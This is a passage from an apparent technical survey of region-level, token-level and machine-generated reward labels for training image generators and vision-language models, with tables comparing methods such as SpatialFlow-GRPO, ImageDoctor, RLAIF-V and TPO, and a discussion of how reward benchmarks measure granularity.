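$$R_{i,r} = \frac{1}{C}\sqrt{m_{i,r}\, a_i}$$

where m is the lower of the region's instruction and preservation scores, and a is the lower of the picture's naturalness and artifact scores. The background has only a preservation score. In the earlier example of the red shirt and the added tree, the rewards before division by the constant C are √(20 × 20) = 20.0 for the shirt, √(15 × 20) = 17.3 for the tree and √(21 × 20) = 20.5 for the background.

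The method then normalizes each reward against regions with the same name in other pictures made for the same instruction:

$$A_{i,r} = \frac{R_{i,r} - \mu_{\text{name}}}{\sigma_{\text{name}} + \epsilon}$$

A shirt's reward is compared only with the rewards of other shirts in the group, so the generator isn't rewarded just because shirts are easier to edit than trees. If a name occurs only once in the group, or if its rewards barely differ, the region gets the whole-image advantage instead. A name could occur only once if SFReward called the same area "shirt" in one picture and "red top" in another.

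Next, Yang and colleagues mix the regional and whole-image advantages:

$$A^{\text{mix}}_{i,r} = (1-\alpha)\,A_i + \alpha\,A_{i,r}$$

α rises along a cosine curve from 0 to 0.5 during the first 500 of 2,000 training steps, so it is 0.07 at step 125 and 0.25 at step 250. Once α reaches 0.5, picture A in the three-picture example has a mixed advantage of −1.06 for the cat and 0 for the coat, so training no longer discourages the good coat but doesn't encourage it either.

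The generator works on a compressed grid in which each position covers a small patch of the picture. Each position inside a box gets that region's advantage, overlapping boxes share their average, and all other positions count as background. The policy ratio is also regional:

$$q_{i,t,r} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|M_r|}\sum_{k \in M_r}\big[\log p_{\text{new}}(k) - \log p_{\text{old}}(k)\big]\Big)$$

M_r is the set of positions in the region, and the two probabilities are the ones the current and earlier models assign to the denoising step at position k. Averaging reduces the noise from individual positions, and the clipping applies to the region as a whole.

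Finally, the loss averages over the positions within each region and weights that average in proportion to the region's area raised to the power b. If a shirt covers 100 of 1,000 positions and the background covers the rest, weighting by area (b = 1) gives the shirt 10 percent of the total weight, and equal weighting (b = 0) gives it half. The paper uses b = 0.7, which gives the shirt 18 percent.

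### Larger gains for the weaker editor

Yang and colleagues trained two editing models with Flow-GRPO and with SpatialFlow-GRPO, using the same training data and SFReward rewards for both methods. They tested the resulting models on two existing benchmarks and on their own MultiEditBench, which has 500 instructions that each require two to five edits. GPT-4.1 grades the edits in MultiEditBench.

| Model and training | GEdit-Bench | ImgEdit-Bench | MultiEditBench |
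|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGen2, no reinforcement learning | 6.42 | 3.44 | 6.41 |
| OmniGen2, whole-image reward | 6.99 | 3.66 | 7.52 |
| OmniGen2, SpatialFlow-GRPO | 7.29 | 3.74 | 8.11 |
| FLUX.2-klein-4B, no reinforcement learning | 6.58 | 3.42 | 7.85 |
| FLUX.2-klein-4B, whole-image reward | 6.73 | 3.50 | 7.97 |
| FLUX.2-klein-4B, SpatialFlow-GRPO | 6.80 | 3.53 | 8.04 |

On GEdit-Bench, OmniGen2 gained 0.57 points with the whole-image reward and 0.87 with the full method. FLUX.2-klein-4B gained only 0.15 and 0.22. For both models, the whole-image reward alone produced about two-thirds of the full method's gain on GEdit-Bench and on MultiEditBench.

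In this experiment, SpatialFlow-GRPO's lead over the whole-image reward for OmniGen2 did not grow with the number of edits. It was 0.66 points with two edits, 0.77 with three, 0.64 with four and 0.31 with five. Only 45 instructions include five edits, so the last figure is uncertain, but the first three show no clear trend. The lead should grow if region scores help by separating good edits from bad ones, so some of the benefit may come from changes that would help with any number of edits, such as giving the edited area more weight relative to the background.

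### Why region scores alone did worse

The ablation makes a weaker case for region scores than the headline results do. When Yang and colleagues replaced the whole-image advantage with region advantages and changed little else, OmniGen2's gain on GEdit-Bench fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The gain grew only after they brought the whole-image advantage back:

| Version | α | b | Gain on GEdit-Bench | Gain on ImgEdit-Bench |
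|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image advantage only | – | – | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Region advantages only | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Mixed with the whole-image advantage | 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Gradual introduction added | up to 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Intermediate area weighting added | up to 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

The third row changes both α and b, so it overstates the effect of mixing. In separate runs that kept b fixed, mixing raised the gain from 0.50 to 0.62 with weighting by area and from 0.52 to 0.70 with equal weighting.

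Local scores need this anchor partly because some qualities don't belong to any single region. A red coat and a cat can each look right while the violinist's face has changed or the cat is lit from the wrong side. SFReward's region rewards already include the naturalness and artifact scores for the whole picture, but they leave out the model's scores for the whole edit, which apparently contain information that the separate regions don't.

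Noise is another likely reason. Suppose twelve coats all score between 19 and 20, and the differences are mostly reward model error. Dividing by their small standard deviation turns these errors into advantages as large as those in a group where half the coats failed. Whole-image scores have the same problem, but with four regions it can occur four times per picture, and a small region is probably harder to score reliably.

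The gain of 0.87 may be partly due to chance. It is the best result from 14 settings that the researchers compared on the same benchmark, and nearby settings did much worse. With α rising to 0.5, the gain was 0.75 for b = 0, 0.68 for 0.5, 0.87 for 0.7, 0.67 for 0.9 and 0.65 for 1, and there is no obvious reason for a sharp peak at 0.7. The evidence for mixing is stronger, since 11 of the 12 mixed settings beat the whole-image reward, while neither of the two settings with region advantages alone did.

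### Waiting until the regions exist

Another reason for an anchor is that the image is only noise at the start of denoising, with no coat or cat yet. In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) estimated the final picture at every step and measured how well it matched the prompt. The match rose steeply and then levelled off after about 11 percent of the process for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14 percent for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21 percent for FLUX.2-dev. By then the main layout was visible.

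Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, used this idea to train generators that write text in pictures, such as the title and small print on a poster. Their reward model finds each piece of text, compares its spelling with the request and marks malformed characters. Their training method, SCANNER, compares the same requested text across a group of pictures. It relies on the whole-image advantage in the early, noisy steps and shifts towards the regional advantages as the noise decreases.

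They compared several ways of using the rewards with Qwen-Image-2512. The scores are edit distances between the requested and rendered text on OneIG-Bench, where lower is better:

| Training | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.54 | 13.06 |
| One score for all the text in a picture | 18.82 | 10.48 |
| Separate scores averaged into one | 19.41 | 11.43 |
| Region advantages only | 17.26 | 9.43 |
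| Whole-image advantage early, region advantages later | 13.44 | 8.56 |

Scoring each piece of text separately did not improve this measure when the researchers averaged the scores before training, but it helped when they applied each score to its own part of the image. Unlike in SpatialFlow-GRPO, region advantages alone beat the whole-image advantage, though the mixture was again best. Text may suit region scores unusually well, because the right answer is known exactly and a misspelt subtitle has little to do with the title above it. Hu and colleagues also used a stronger penalty to keep the background closer to the original model, and this penalty may itself have served as an anchor.

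SCANNER also handles missing elements, which have no region to mark. If a picture lacks a requested title, SCANNER gives the title a reward of zero and applies the penalty to the area where the title appears in other pictures in the group. This works only if at least one of those pictures includes the title.

### Flaw heatmaps as a reward

*ImageDoctor* takes a different approach, with no named regions. Its reward model, trained on RichHF-18K, predicts that dataset's four scores and its heatmaps of implausible and mismatched areas. The accompanying training method, DenseFlow-GRPO, adds a reward for each pixel to the reward for the picture, then normalizes the sum at every pixel across the group:

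$$R(i, h, w) = R_i + R^{\text{pixel}}_i(h, w)$$

Suppose picture A has a whole-image reward of 0.7 and picture B has 0.5, but A's violinist has a six-fingered hand, and each pixel of that hand carries a penalty of 0.4. A's total at the hand is then 0.3, below B's 0.5, so A gets an advantage of −1 there and +1 everywhere else. Every pixel's total includes the whole-image reward, which anchors this method from the start.

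A heatmap can penalize a flaw that nobody thought to name, but the comparison between pictures is cruder. If the violinist's hand is on the left in one picture and on the right in another, the method may compare the hand with a patch of sky. Hu and colleagues raise this objection to pixel-level methods in general.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on Pick-a-Pic prompts and graded the results with other reward models:

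| Reward for training | ImageReward | CLIPScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.951 | 2.903 |
| PickScore | 1.002 | 0.941 | 2.940 |
| ImageDoctor, scores only | 1.029 | 0.956 | 2.960 |
| ImageDoctor, scores and heatmaps | 1.100 | 0.969 | 3.000 |

Adding the heatmaps improved all three measures. On ImageReward, the scores alone account for three-quarters of the total gain. All three measures rate the picture as a whole, so the results don't show whether hands or faces improved. The mismatch heatmaps probably contributed little, since their correlation with the human ones was only 0.225.

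An ablation in *ImageDoctor* also helps answer whether learning to predict heatmaps makes a reward model's scores more accurate, which Liang and colleagues' experiments left open. A version trained only on the scores had an average correlation of 0.660 with human ratings, and a version that also learned the heatmaps had 0.655. The correlation rose to 0.720 when the model learned to draw boxes around possible flaws and explain them before scoring. In this experiment, the heatmaps were useful as a training signal for the generator but didn't improve the scores.

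### Spreading one score with attention

All of these methods need a reward model that judges parts of a picture. Shen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, instead keep the ordinary whole-image reward and use the generator's own attention to decide where it should count most. As the generator denoises a picture, its attention weights measure how strongly each position draws on each word of the prompt. STAR averages the weights for the important words, such as "red coat" and "cat", to get a map H for each denoising step. It then multiplies the whole-image advantage by a factor that depends on the map:

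$$A_i(u) = A_i\left[1 + (\lambda - 1)\,\frac{H(u) - \min H}{\max H - \min H}\right]$$

The factor ranges from 1 at the position u with the least attention to λ at the position with the most. With λ = 2, an advantage of −0.71 stays the same in the part of the background with the least attention and doubles to −1.42 where attention is highest.

Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way raised its GenEval score to 97.6 percent, compared with 95 percent for Flow-GRPO. Text accuracy reached 97.6 percent, compared with the 92 percent reported by Liu and colleagues, and the average PickScore was 23.60, compared with their 23.31. The method added less than 2 percent to the training time and required no new labels. The Flow-GRPO results in the GenEval comparison are identical to the published ones, so differences between the training runs might explain part of the improvement.

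*SGA-Flow-GRPO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar map from the gradient of the reward with respect to the picture. With the same generator, their method reached 95 percent on GenEval after 1,800 training steps, while their Flow-GRPO comparison reached 92 percent after 4,800.

These results suggest that developers don't need human labels just to find the objects a prompt mentions. But attention can't show which of those objects is wrong. STAR multiplies the advantage by a positive number, which never changes its sign. In the tie between pictures A and B, the advantage is zero, so the model still learns nothing. In the group of three, STAR penalizes A's good coat more heavily than Flow-GRPO does, because the coat is in the prompt.

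### Separate judgments and where they apply

STAR's experiments don't show how much it loses by having only one judgment per picture. Yu and Lu tested this directly by training FLUX.2-dev on prompts that they had built from lists of facts, such as "four bicycles", "white" and "in front of the cows". A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, checked each fact separately, and its attention showed which part of the picture the fact concerned. All the trained versions below used the same number of pictures and updates:

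| Advantages | Where they apply | GenEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 83.16 |
| One per picture | Everywhere equally | 84.54 |
| One per picture | Weighted by attention | 84.91 |
| One per fact | Everywhere equally | 85.12 |
| One per fact | Maps shuffled between facts | 85.00 |
| One per fact | Each fact's own map | 85.95 |

Weighting a single advantage by attention, which is close to what STAR does, added 0.37 points to the plain whole-image result. Separate judgments without locations added 0.58. Using both added 1.41, more than the sum of the two. Shuffled maps were no better than no maps, so the gain depended on matching each judgment with the right place. The differences are small, and the same Qwen model supplied the training rewards and graded the test. Still, the full method also scored highest on a separate test of overall image quality.

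Changing what the whole-image reward measured made a bigger difference. When the team trained FLUX.2-dev with a general preference reward instead of the checked facts, its GenEval 2 score fell to 81.85, below the untrained model's score. In a sample of about 308,000 pictures from four recent generators, PickScore and GenEval 2 agreed on which of two pictures was better only 52.5 to 56.7 percent of the time, depending on the generator. Even if such a reward were spread over the right objects, it wouldn't measure whether there were four bicycles.

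Yu and Lu's method used no human region labels, but it works only for faults that contradict something in the prompt. Human labels seem hardest to replace for other flaws, such as a sixth finger. *ImageDoctor* comes closest to testing the value of human labels, because its heatmaps come from a model trained on human clicks. But it compares these heatmaps only with whole-image scores, so it doesn't show whether they would beat flaw maps made without human labels.

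## Fine-grained labels made by models and tools

Attention can show where the objects named in a prompt appear, but not which of them are wrong. Researchers have used vision-language models, object detectors and deliberately planted errors to get that judgment without an annotator. Such labels are cheap enough to collect by the million, but their accuracy depends on how much of the judgment a model or tool can check.

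### Splitting a response into claims

A vision-language model that grades whole descriptions badly may still be able to answer a yes-or-no question about one detail. *FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) bases its labelling method on this idea. ChatGPT divides a response into sub-sentences and lists the facts in each, sorted into objects, attributes and relations. LLaVA 1.5 then checks each fact against the image. If any fact of a given type fails this check, the sub-sentence gets an error label for that type.

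ChatGPT might split "She holds a red umbrella" into the facts "There is an umbrella", "The umbrella is red" and "A woman holds an umbrella". If LLaVA 1.5 rejects only the second fact, the sentence has an attribute error but no object or relation error. The label gives the type of error but doesn't mark the word "red".

Jing and Du used 3,500 images to train three reward models, one for each type of error. In reinforcement learning, each model's penalty goes to the last token of the sub-sentence, as in the text-only method by Wu and colleagues. The policy was LLaVA-7B:

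| Reward | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination (%) | Captions with an invented object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 67 | 7.0 |
| One reward model for the whole response | 60 | 7.0 |
| Three reward models, without objects | 56 | 6.8 |
| Three reward models, without attributes | 45 | 6.3 |
| Three reward models, without relations | 44 | 6.4 |
| All three reward models | 36 | 6.2 |

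The gap between 60 and 36 percent was measured on MMHal-Bench, which has only 96 questions, and the same change improved the captions by less than one point. The single reward model also differed from the other three in how it was trained and how often it gave a reward, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Jing and Du report no human check of the labels.

Several of the RLHF-V researchers did make such a check in *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, so that they share a style. A language model splits each response into separate claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each claim into a question such as "Is the umbrella red?" An open vision-language model answers the questions, and the response's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more probable than "yes". The higher-scoring response becomes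 the preferred one in a DPO pair.

The detail therefore disappears before training, because DPO receives only a winner and a loser. Splitting still made the choice of winner much more accurate. Yu and colleagues measured how often people thought the winner was at least as good as the loser, with ties counting as agreement. They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on equal amounts of each kind of data:

| Source of the labels | Agreement with people (%) | Responses with an invented object after training (%) |
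|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, one score per response | 66.7 | 53.1 |
| OmniLMM 12B, separate claims | 90.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4V, whole responses (VLFeedback) | 92.3 | 37.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, separate claims | 96.7 | 20.6 |

The first and last rows use the same labelling model, so the 30-point difference in agreement comes from the splitting. Without splitting, training barely reduced the share of responses with an invented object, which was 54.5 percent for the untrained model. The comparison with VLFeedback is less direct because its responses came from other models.

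However, the score tends to favor responses that make fewer claims, because they have fewer chances to be wrong, and it doesn't penalize a response for leaving out the dog. Yu and colleagues drop pairs with very short winners until winners and losers have nearly the same average length. This removes much of the incentive to be brief, but a response of normal length can still be padded with opinions, which the method doesn't count.

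In newer work, the reward model itself does the checking. Perceval, the model in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, extracts the claims about an image, compares each with the image and returns the false ones for use in reinforcement learning.

### Planting errors in true text

Developers can also insert an error into a correct text, so they know exactly where the error is. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *TLDR* to train a reward model that scores every token.

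They started with question-and-answer pairs about images and more than 120,000 captions, most of which a language model had assembled from such answers. Llama-3.1-70B, working from the text alone, made a small change to each pair or caption, such as turning a blue umbrella red. For captions, they asked for eight kinds of change, including to counts, positions and written text. A further check discarded paraphrases and changes of the wrong kind. They then compared the altered text with the original to find which tokens to label as false.

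Fu and colleagues also trained the same network on the same texts with one label per response. Only the detail of the labels differs between the two versions, which makes this a clean test of granularity. Compared with response labels, token labels raised accuracy at telling correct responses from altered ones from 81.1 to 83.1 percent for PaliGemma-3B and from 86.7 to 88.2 percent for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. The smaller model's token-level accuracy was 98.6 percent, but more than 95 percent of the tokens are correct, so marking every token as correct would also score above 95 percent.

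The error locations were more useful for repairing text. The token-level model flagged 25 of 800 image captions written by GPT-4V. When GPT-4V was given the suspect tokens, it revised 21 of the 25 captions, and human judges rated 12 revisions better, 7 equal and 2 worse. When it was told only that the caption contained an error, it revised 15, and the judges rated 2 better, 11 equal and 2 worse.

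The planted errors in *HalLoc* are meant to resemble real ones. The researchers first built a database of about 160,000 questions with wrong answers. Some answers borrow a property from another object in the picture, so that a shelf near a glass window becomes a glass shelf. Others combine things that often occur together, and some are actual mistakes by LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, which the researchers accepted only if three vision-language models agreed that the image didn't support them.

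GPT-4 then finds the place in a true text that answers the question and replaces the right answer with the wrong one. If the text doesn't contain the answer, GPT-4 adds a phrase. It checks the result and tries up to three times. In captions, insertion succeeded for 57 percent of object errors and 61 percent of scene errors, but only 33 percent of attribute errors and 30 percent of relationship errors. The finished captions are therefore skewed toward object and scene errors.

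Human workers checked 100 samples from each of the dataset's three parts and confirmed that the marked words were false in 91 percent of cases. A detector trained on the data had an F1 of 0.91 for finding planted errors in single sentences, but only 0.71 in captions averaging 58 words. The captions are closer than single sentences to the responses that developers usually want to reward.

### A false caption for a true picture

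Planted errors can also produce region labels for images. *Mismatch Quest* (Gordon, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) keeps the image and changes its caption. It picks a noun, adjective, verb or spatial relation, and the language model PaLM 2 writes a caption that contradicts the original on that point. PaLM 2 also explains the contradiction, identifies the false words and names the object to mark in the image. A second model checks that the new caption contradicts the original and that the explanation agrees with the original. The object detector GroundingDINO then draws a box around the named object.

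If the original caption is "a violinist playing on a rooftop at sunset", the new one might have a cellist instead. Paired with the new caption, the image looks like an image generator's failure to follow a prompt, with a box around the violinist and the note "The person is playing a violin, not a cello." The method also gives some missing objects a location. One caption in the dataset mentions a toaster in a kitchen, but the image shows a refrigerator instead, so the box goes around the refrigerator.

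Gordon and colleagues produced 3 million examples, including the unaltered pairs, and 91 percent of a sample of 300 passed manual inspection. For their test set, they used PaLM 2 and GroundingDINO to turn people's existing written descriptions of mismatches into combined feedback and boxes. Three people judged each case, and all three accepted 66 percent. The two rates are closer than they seem, because if each person independently accepted 87 percent of cases, all three would accept about 66 percent. The finished test set contains only the cases that all three accepted, so it's probably easier than a random sample of mismatches.

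### Adding noise to the photograph

Another way to label tokens requires no second model at all. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, compare the policy's predictions with and without a clear view of the image. For each token y_i, they take the model's raw score ℓ, before the scores become probabilities, and subtract the score that the same token gets when the image is noisy:

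$$s_i = \ell(y_i \mid \text{clear image}) - \ell(y_i \mid \text{noisy image})$$

A word like "umbrella" should have a high s, because the model needs the picture to choose it, while "a" should have a value near zero. The method, TPO, turns s into a factor for each token:

$$c_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + \sigma(s_i) & \text{in the preferred response} \\ 1.5 - \sigma(s_i) & \text{in the rejected response} \end{cases}$$

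The DPO loss then multiplies each token's probability by its factor. If s is 0, the factor is 1. If s is 2, the factor is 1.38 in the preferred response and 0.62 in the rejected one. A higher s lowers the loss in both responses, so training pushes the model to rely more on the image for every word, right or wrong.

Gu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 5,000 preference pairs from the RLHF-V project. TPO ignored the human span labels in this data:

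| Training | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination, of 96 | F1 on AMBER's yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 74.3 |
| Ordinary DPO | 56 | 82.1 |
| RLHF-V's weighted DPO, with human span labels | 58 | 78.5 |
| TPO | 49 | 85.0 |
| TPO with the factors reversed | 62 | 80.7 |

The reversed version did worse than ordinary DPO on both tests, so the direction of the signal matters. On the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, TPO lowered the MMHal-Bench rate from 29.0 to 18.8 percent, while ordinary DPO lowered it only to 28.1. But neither method changed Qwen2-VL-7B's AMBER score by more than 0.1 points.

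Two other results make it less clear why TPO works. TPO still clearly beat DPO when the researchers added no noise, which they attribute to small losses from converting the image to another format and back. Training also raised the average s in the model's responses from 1.48 to 5.67 for nouns and adjectives, but also from 0.83 to 4.59 for all other tokens. Adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so some of this increase may not reflect greater use of the image.

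A word can depend heavily on the image and still be wrong, so even a perfect measure of that dependence wouldn't measure accuracy. For example, the model might call the umbrella red because it has confused the umbrella with the cyclist's red jacket. TPO learns which response is better from the human preference pair, and s only affects how training spreads that judgment over the words.

### Detectors, depth estimates and text readers

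Specialized vision tools can check some claims more precisely than a general vision-language model. In *Spatial Preference Rewarding for MLLMs Spatial Understanding*, Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2025) use such tools to teach vision-language models to describe part of a photograph and give the coordinates of each object. They choose a random region with several objects and have the model describe it in several ways. CLIP scores how well each description matches the region. A second score measures how well the boxes for each description cover the objects in the region, counting only boxes that overlap an object by at least half. The total weights CLIP's score at 0.8 and the box score at 0.2.

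Before pairing the best and worst descriptions for DPO, the researchers replace the boxes in the best description with the matching reference boxes and delete those without a match. This matters because the box score is fairly lenient about bad coordinates. GroundingDINO's boxes are in both the reference set and the evaluated set, so an object that the detector finds can count as covered even if the model's own box is off. The method needs no new human labels, but many of its reference boxes come from Objects365, a human-annotated dataset.

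For image generators, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialReward*, turn a prompt into a list of requirements and check each with a suitable tool. (Another paper called *SpatialReward* concerns image editing.) A fine-tuned vision-language model extracts the objects, their properties and their positions from the prompt. An object detector finds and counts the objects, a depth estimator orders them from near to far, and a text reader finds any writing. Two of the rewards are

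$$R_{\text{count}} = e^{-|N - N^*|}, \qquad R_{\text{text}} = \text{similarity} \times \text{share of the text inside the object}$$

where N is the number of objects found and N* the number requested. If the prompt asks for four bicycles and the detector finds three, the count reward is 0.37. If a shop sign has the right word but 30 percent of the lettering runs off its edge, the text reward is 0.7.

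Rules like these don't distinguish well between relations such as "on" and "above". Qwen2.5-VL therefore receives the boxes and the tools' results, reasons step by step and scores each relation. The final reward adds up the scores for everything the prompt requires and subtracts those for anything it excludes. Zhou and colleagues found that training Stable Diffusion and FLUX models with this reward improved their spatial accuracy. But their benchmark also uses specialized vision models as judges, so a generator that learned to exploit a tool's mistakes could score well on it.

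Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed a similar failure in *Getting Space Right*. They trained generators on benchmark prompts, using the benchmark's own detector rules as the reward. Scores on that benchmark kept rising, but scores on other tests eventually fell below those of the untrained model. Tan and colleagues blame rules that fail in unfamiliar scenes, especially when one object hides part of another, and training prompts that were too complex from the start.

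The reward model, SpatialCritic, selects which tools to use. It splits the prompt into claims, identifies those it can't verify by visual inspection alone, and plans tool calls for them. For "Two of the three dogs face the fountain, but one faces away from it", it locates the dogs and the fountain, measures each dog's orientation and counts the results. It uses fixed routines for common relations and combines tools from a catalogue for unusual ones.

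SpatialCritic's training data consists of image pairs that differ in one planned respect. A language model writes a prompt and variants that each break one requirement, and the same generator draws both versions. A large vision-language model checks each pair, and human annotators then remove any pair whose difference isn't the planned one. SpatialCritic is trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for choosing the right image, −1 for choosing the wrong one, and a small penalty for correct answers that use too many tokens.

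SpatialCritic has 8 billion parameters and was right 95.1 percent of the time on the team's own test, ahead of a general model 40 times its size. Used as a reward in training, it helped raise Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's average benchmark score from 78.4 to 83.9. Part of the gain came from a new training schedule that moves from simple spatial skills to complex scenes.

### Plausible errors get through

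*FGAIF* and *RLAIF-V* both depend on a model correctly answering short questions about an image. Jing and Du argue that models seldom hallucinate on such questions, but *HalLoc* found an important exception when it tested vision-language models on combinations that often occur together, half of them true and half false. Accuracy was 64 to 71 percent for relationships, 47 to 52 percent for attributes and only 33 to 35 percent for scenes, such as the weather or location. The published figures imply that the models answered "yes" to more than nine in ten of the false scene questions.

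A labelling model with this tendency would approve the errors that a policy is most likely to make. For example, if both models associate umbrellas with rain, the labelling model may confirm the policy's claim that it is raining in a picture of someone holding an umbrella on a dry day.

Labels can still be useful when the same model writes and labels the responses. In one *RLAIF-V* experiment, OmniLMM 12B labelled its own responses, and the share of responses that mentioned an invented object fell from 19.4 to 4.5 percent. Checking a claim for mistakes is apparently easier than avoiding them. But in a human evaluation that counted every type of hallucination, the share of faulty responses fell only from 52.7 to 35.6 percent. The model may be unable to recognize some of the remaining errors.

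### Planted errors and real ones

A detector can learn to recognize planted errors without learning to find natural ones. In *TLDR*, human annotators checked the reward model on 100 images with captions generated by three models and found sentence-level false-negative rates of 8.7 to 10.5 percent. Since the model treats correct text as the positive class, the false negatives are presumably correct sentences that it flagged as wrong. If so, the rates don't measure how many errors it missed.

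It may have missed many hallucinations. It flagged 25 of GPT-4V's 800 captions, or 3 percent, whereas people found hallucinations in 45.9 percent of GPT-4V's responses in the *RLAIF-V* evaluation. The images and prompts were different, and many of the *RLAIF-V* questions were chosen to provoke mistakes, so the true gap is probably smaller, but a fifteenfold difference is hard to explain by the prompts alone.

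Realistic errors may not be enough either, because a policy learns most from its own mistakes. After Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the human corrections of other models' responses from *RLHF-V*, 28.5 percent of its responses had an invented object. The figure was 10.1 percent when they instead used machine-labelled pairs of the model's own responses to the same prompts. Using the human-written texts as the preferred responses in those pairs raised it to 25.7 percent. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using the policy's own responses than for preferring machine judgments to human ones. Adding the human corrections to the machine-labelled data improved results further.

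### What the tools leave out

All of these methods check whether words and pictures agree, so they miss flaws such as a sixth finger. They also mostly can't judge quality, mood or usefulness. *FGAIF* tells ChatGPT not to treat a scene's atmosphere as an object, and *RLAIF-V* discards subjective statements before checking the rest.

Developers can ask general vision-language models about visual flaws, but in the SDG-30K experiments these models reported flaws in most of the pictures where annotators had found none.

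### The case for human annotators

*MM-RLHF* argues for human annotation partly because people notice problems that an automatic pipeline isn't designed to detect. Its example is the unsolvable geometry problem, which automatic annotation missed. Splitting the answer into claims wouldn't have helped, because nobody can check the length of an undetermined side by looking at the diagram. A current frontier model would very likely notice the missing information, but most of these pipelines use much smaller labelling models.

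Later results also show that human labels don't guarantee a better reward model. Skywork-VL Reward, trained on data that GPT-4o helped clean, did far better on VL-RewardBench than a model trained only on the project's human-ranked pairs. Those are whole-response labels, and the two models differ in other ways, but the range of the data seems to have mattered more than who judged it.

People and models can divide the work, as they did for SFReward-14K and SpatialCritic. Machine labels can also speed up human labeling. Fu and colleagues had three annotators correct faulty image captions. The annotators averaged 111 seconds per caption when they knew only that something was wrong, and 33 seconds when the reward model had highlighted the suspect words. But the researchers didn't compare the quality of the corrections, and an annotator who goes straight to the highlighted words may overlook an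 error that the model missed.

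## How benchmarks measure the effect of granularity

Researchers can test the reward model trained on a set of labels, check whether it finds the right faults, or examine the policy trained with it. These tests often give conflicting results, and few were designed to compare coarse labels with fine ones.

### Choosing between whole outputs

Most reward-model benchmarks measure pairwise accuracy on complete outputs. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 expert-annotated pairs of answers from vision-language models, covering six areas from general correctness to safety. The best models at the time reached 72 percent accuracy.

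Scores have risen a good deal since. DT2IT-MRM reaches 79.3 percent on the 4,711 public pairs. *MSRL* reports 91.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, but that figure is a mean over four categories, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models to write their own criteria and weights for each instruction before scoring generated and edited images. Its editing model scored 85.6 percent on EditReward-Bench from the EditScore project and 46.4 percent on a different benchmark of the same name from the EditReward project, so an EditReward-Bench score is hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark it comes from. The EditScore version is more common. *PreserveReward* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used only the consistency part of that version, which tests whether an edit leaves everything else unchanged. On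 that part, the paper's larger model scored 84.7 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 82.7 percent.

| Benchmark | Contents | Metric | Leading scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,247 pairs of answers about images | Accuracy overall, or averaged over three categories | DT2IT-MRM 83.5 overall |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 pairs in six areas | Accuracy | DT2IT-MRM 79.3; Gemini 3 Pro 91.1 as a category mean |
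| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Image generation, editing, mixed text and images, reasoning | Accuracy for each task | RubricRM 72.0 on generation, 75.4 on editing |
| EditReward-Bench (EditScore) | Pairs of edited images | Accuracy on instructions, consistency and overall | RubricRM 85.6 overall |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 pairs | Accuracy on pairs, and on queries with every pair correct | BaseReward 91.8 and 80.4 |
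| Omni-RewardBench | 3,725 pairs in nine tasks, including video and audio | Accuracy with and without ties | 66.5 and 73.7 at publication |

People supplied or checked the preferences in all six benchmarks. Only the last, *Omni-Reward*, changes the question from pair to pair. Annotators wrote a criterion for each comparison, and three people then judged the two outputs by that criterion alone. The picture of the six-fingered violinist at sunset would win under "the picture shows a sunset" and lose under "the hands look natural". A reward model that ignores the criterion ranks the pictures the same way both times and gets one comparison wrong. Judging by one criterion comes closer to testing separate qualities than an overall verdict does, but it still doesn't require the model to locate the flawed hand.

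Overall scores also depend on the mix of categories in a benchmark. The published category scores for VL-RewardBench imply that about 60 percent of its pairs concern hallucination, so a model that is good at spotting invented objects can score well overall while being mediocre at general questions. DT2IT-MRM, for example, scores 91.3 percent on hallucination and 63.0 percent on general questions.

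Mistakes in running a benchmark can affect scores far more than the labels do. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues found that the published evaluation of R1-Reward always put the preferred answer first and used unreliable code to read the verdicts. The published mean on VL-RewardBench was 71.4 percent, but their evaluation of the released model gave 46.6 percent. This casts doubt on R1-Reward's other published results too.

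### Finding the fault

Localization tests compare the words or areas that a model marks with those that people marked. SHEEP does this for text, and SDG-30K and RichHF-18K do it for images. Scores look low compared with pairwise accuracy, partly because annotators often disagree about what to mark.

These tests directly measure the skill that span and region labels are supposed to train. A reward model that outputs only one number can't be evaluated on them because it doesn't mark spans or regions. Comparing coarse and fine labels therefore requires a different measure that works for both kinds of model.

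### Testing the trained policy

Object HalBench and CHAIR, a closely related measure based on a fixed list of common objects, check image descriptions only for objects that aren't in the picture. Neither would count the red umbrella as an error, because the photograph does contain an umbrella and only the colour is wrong. A project could therefore pay for thousands of labels on wrong colours, eliminate those errors, and see no change in either score.

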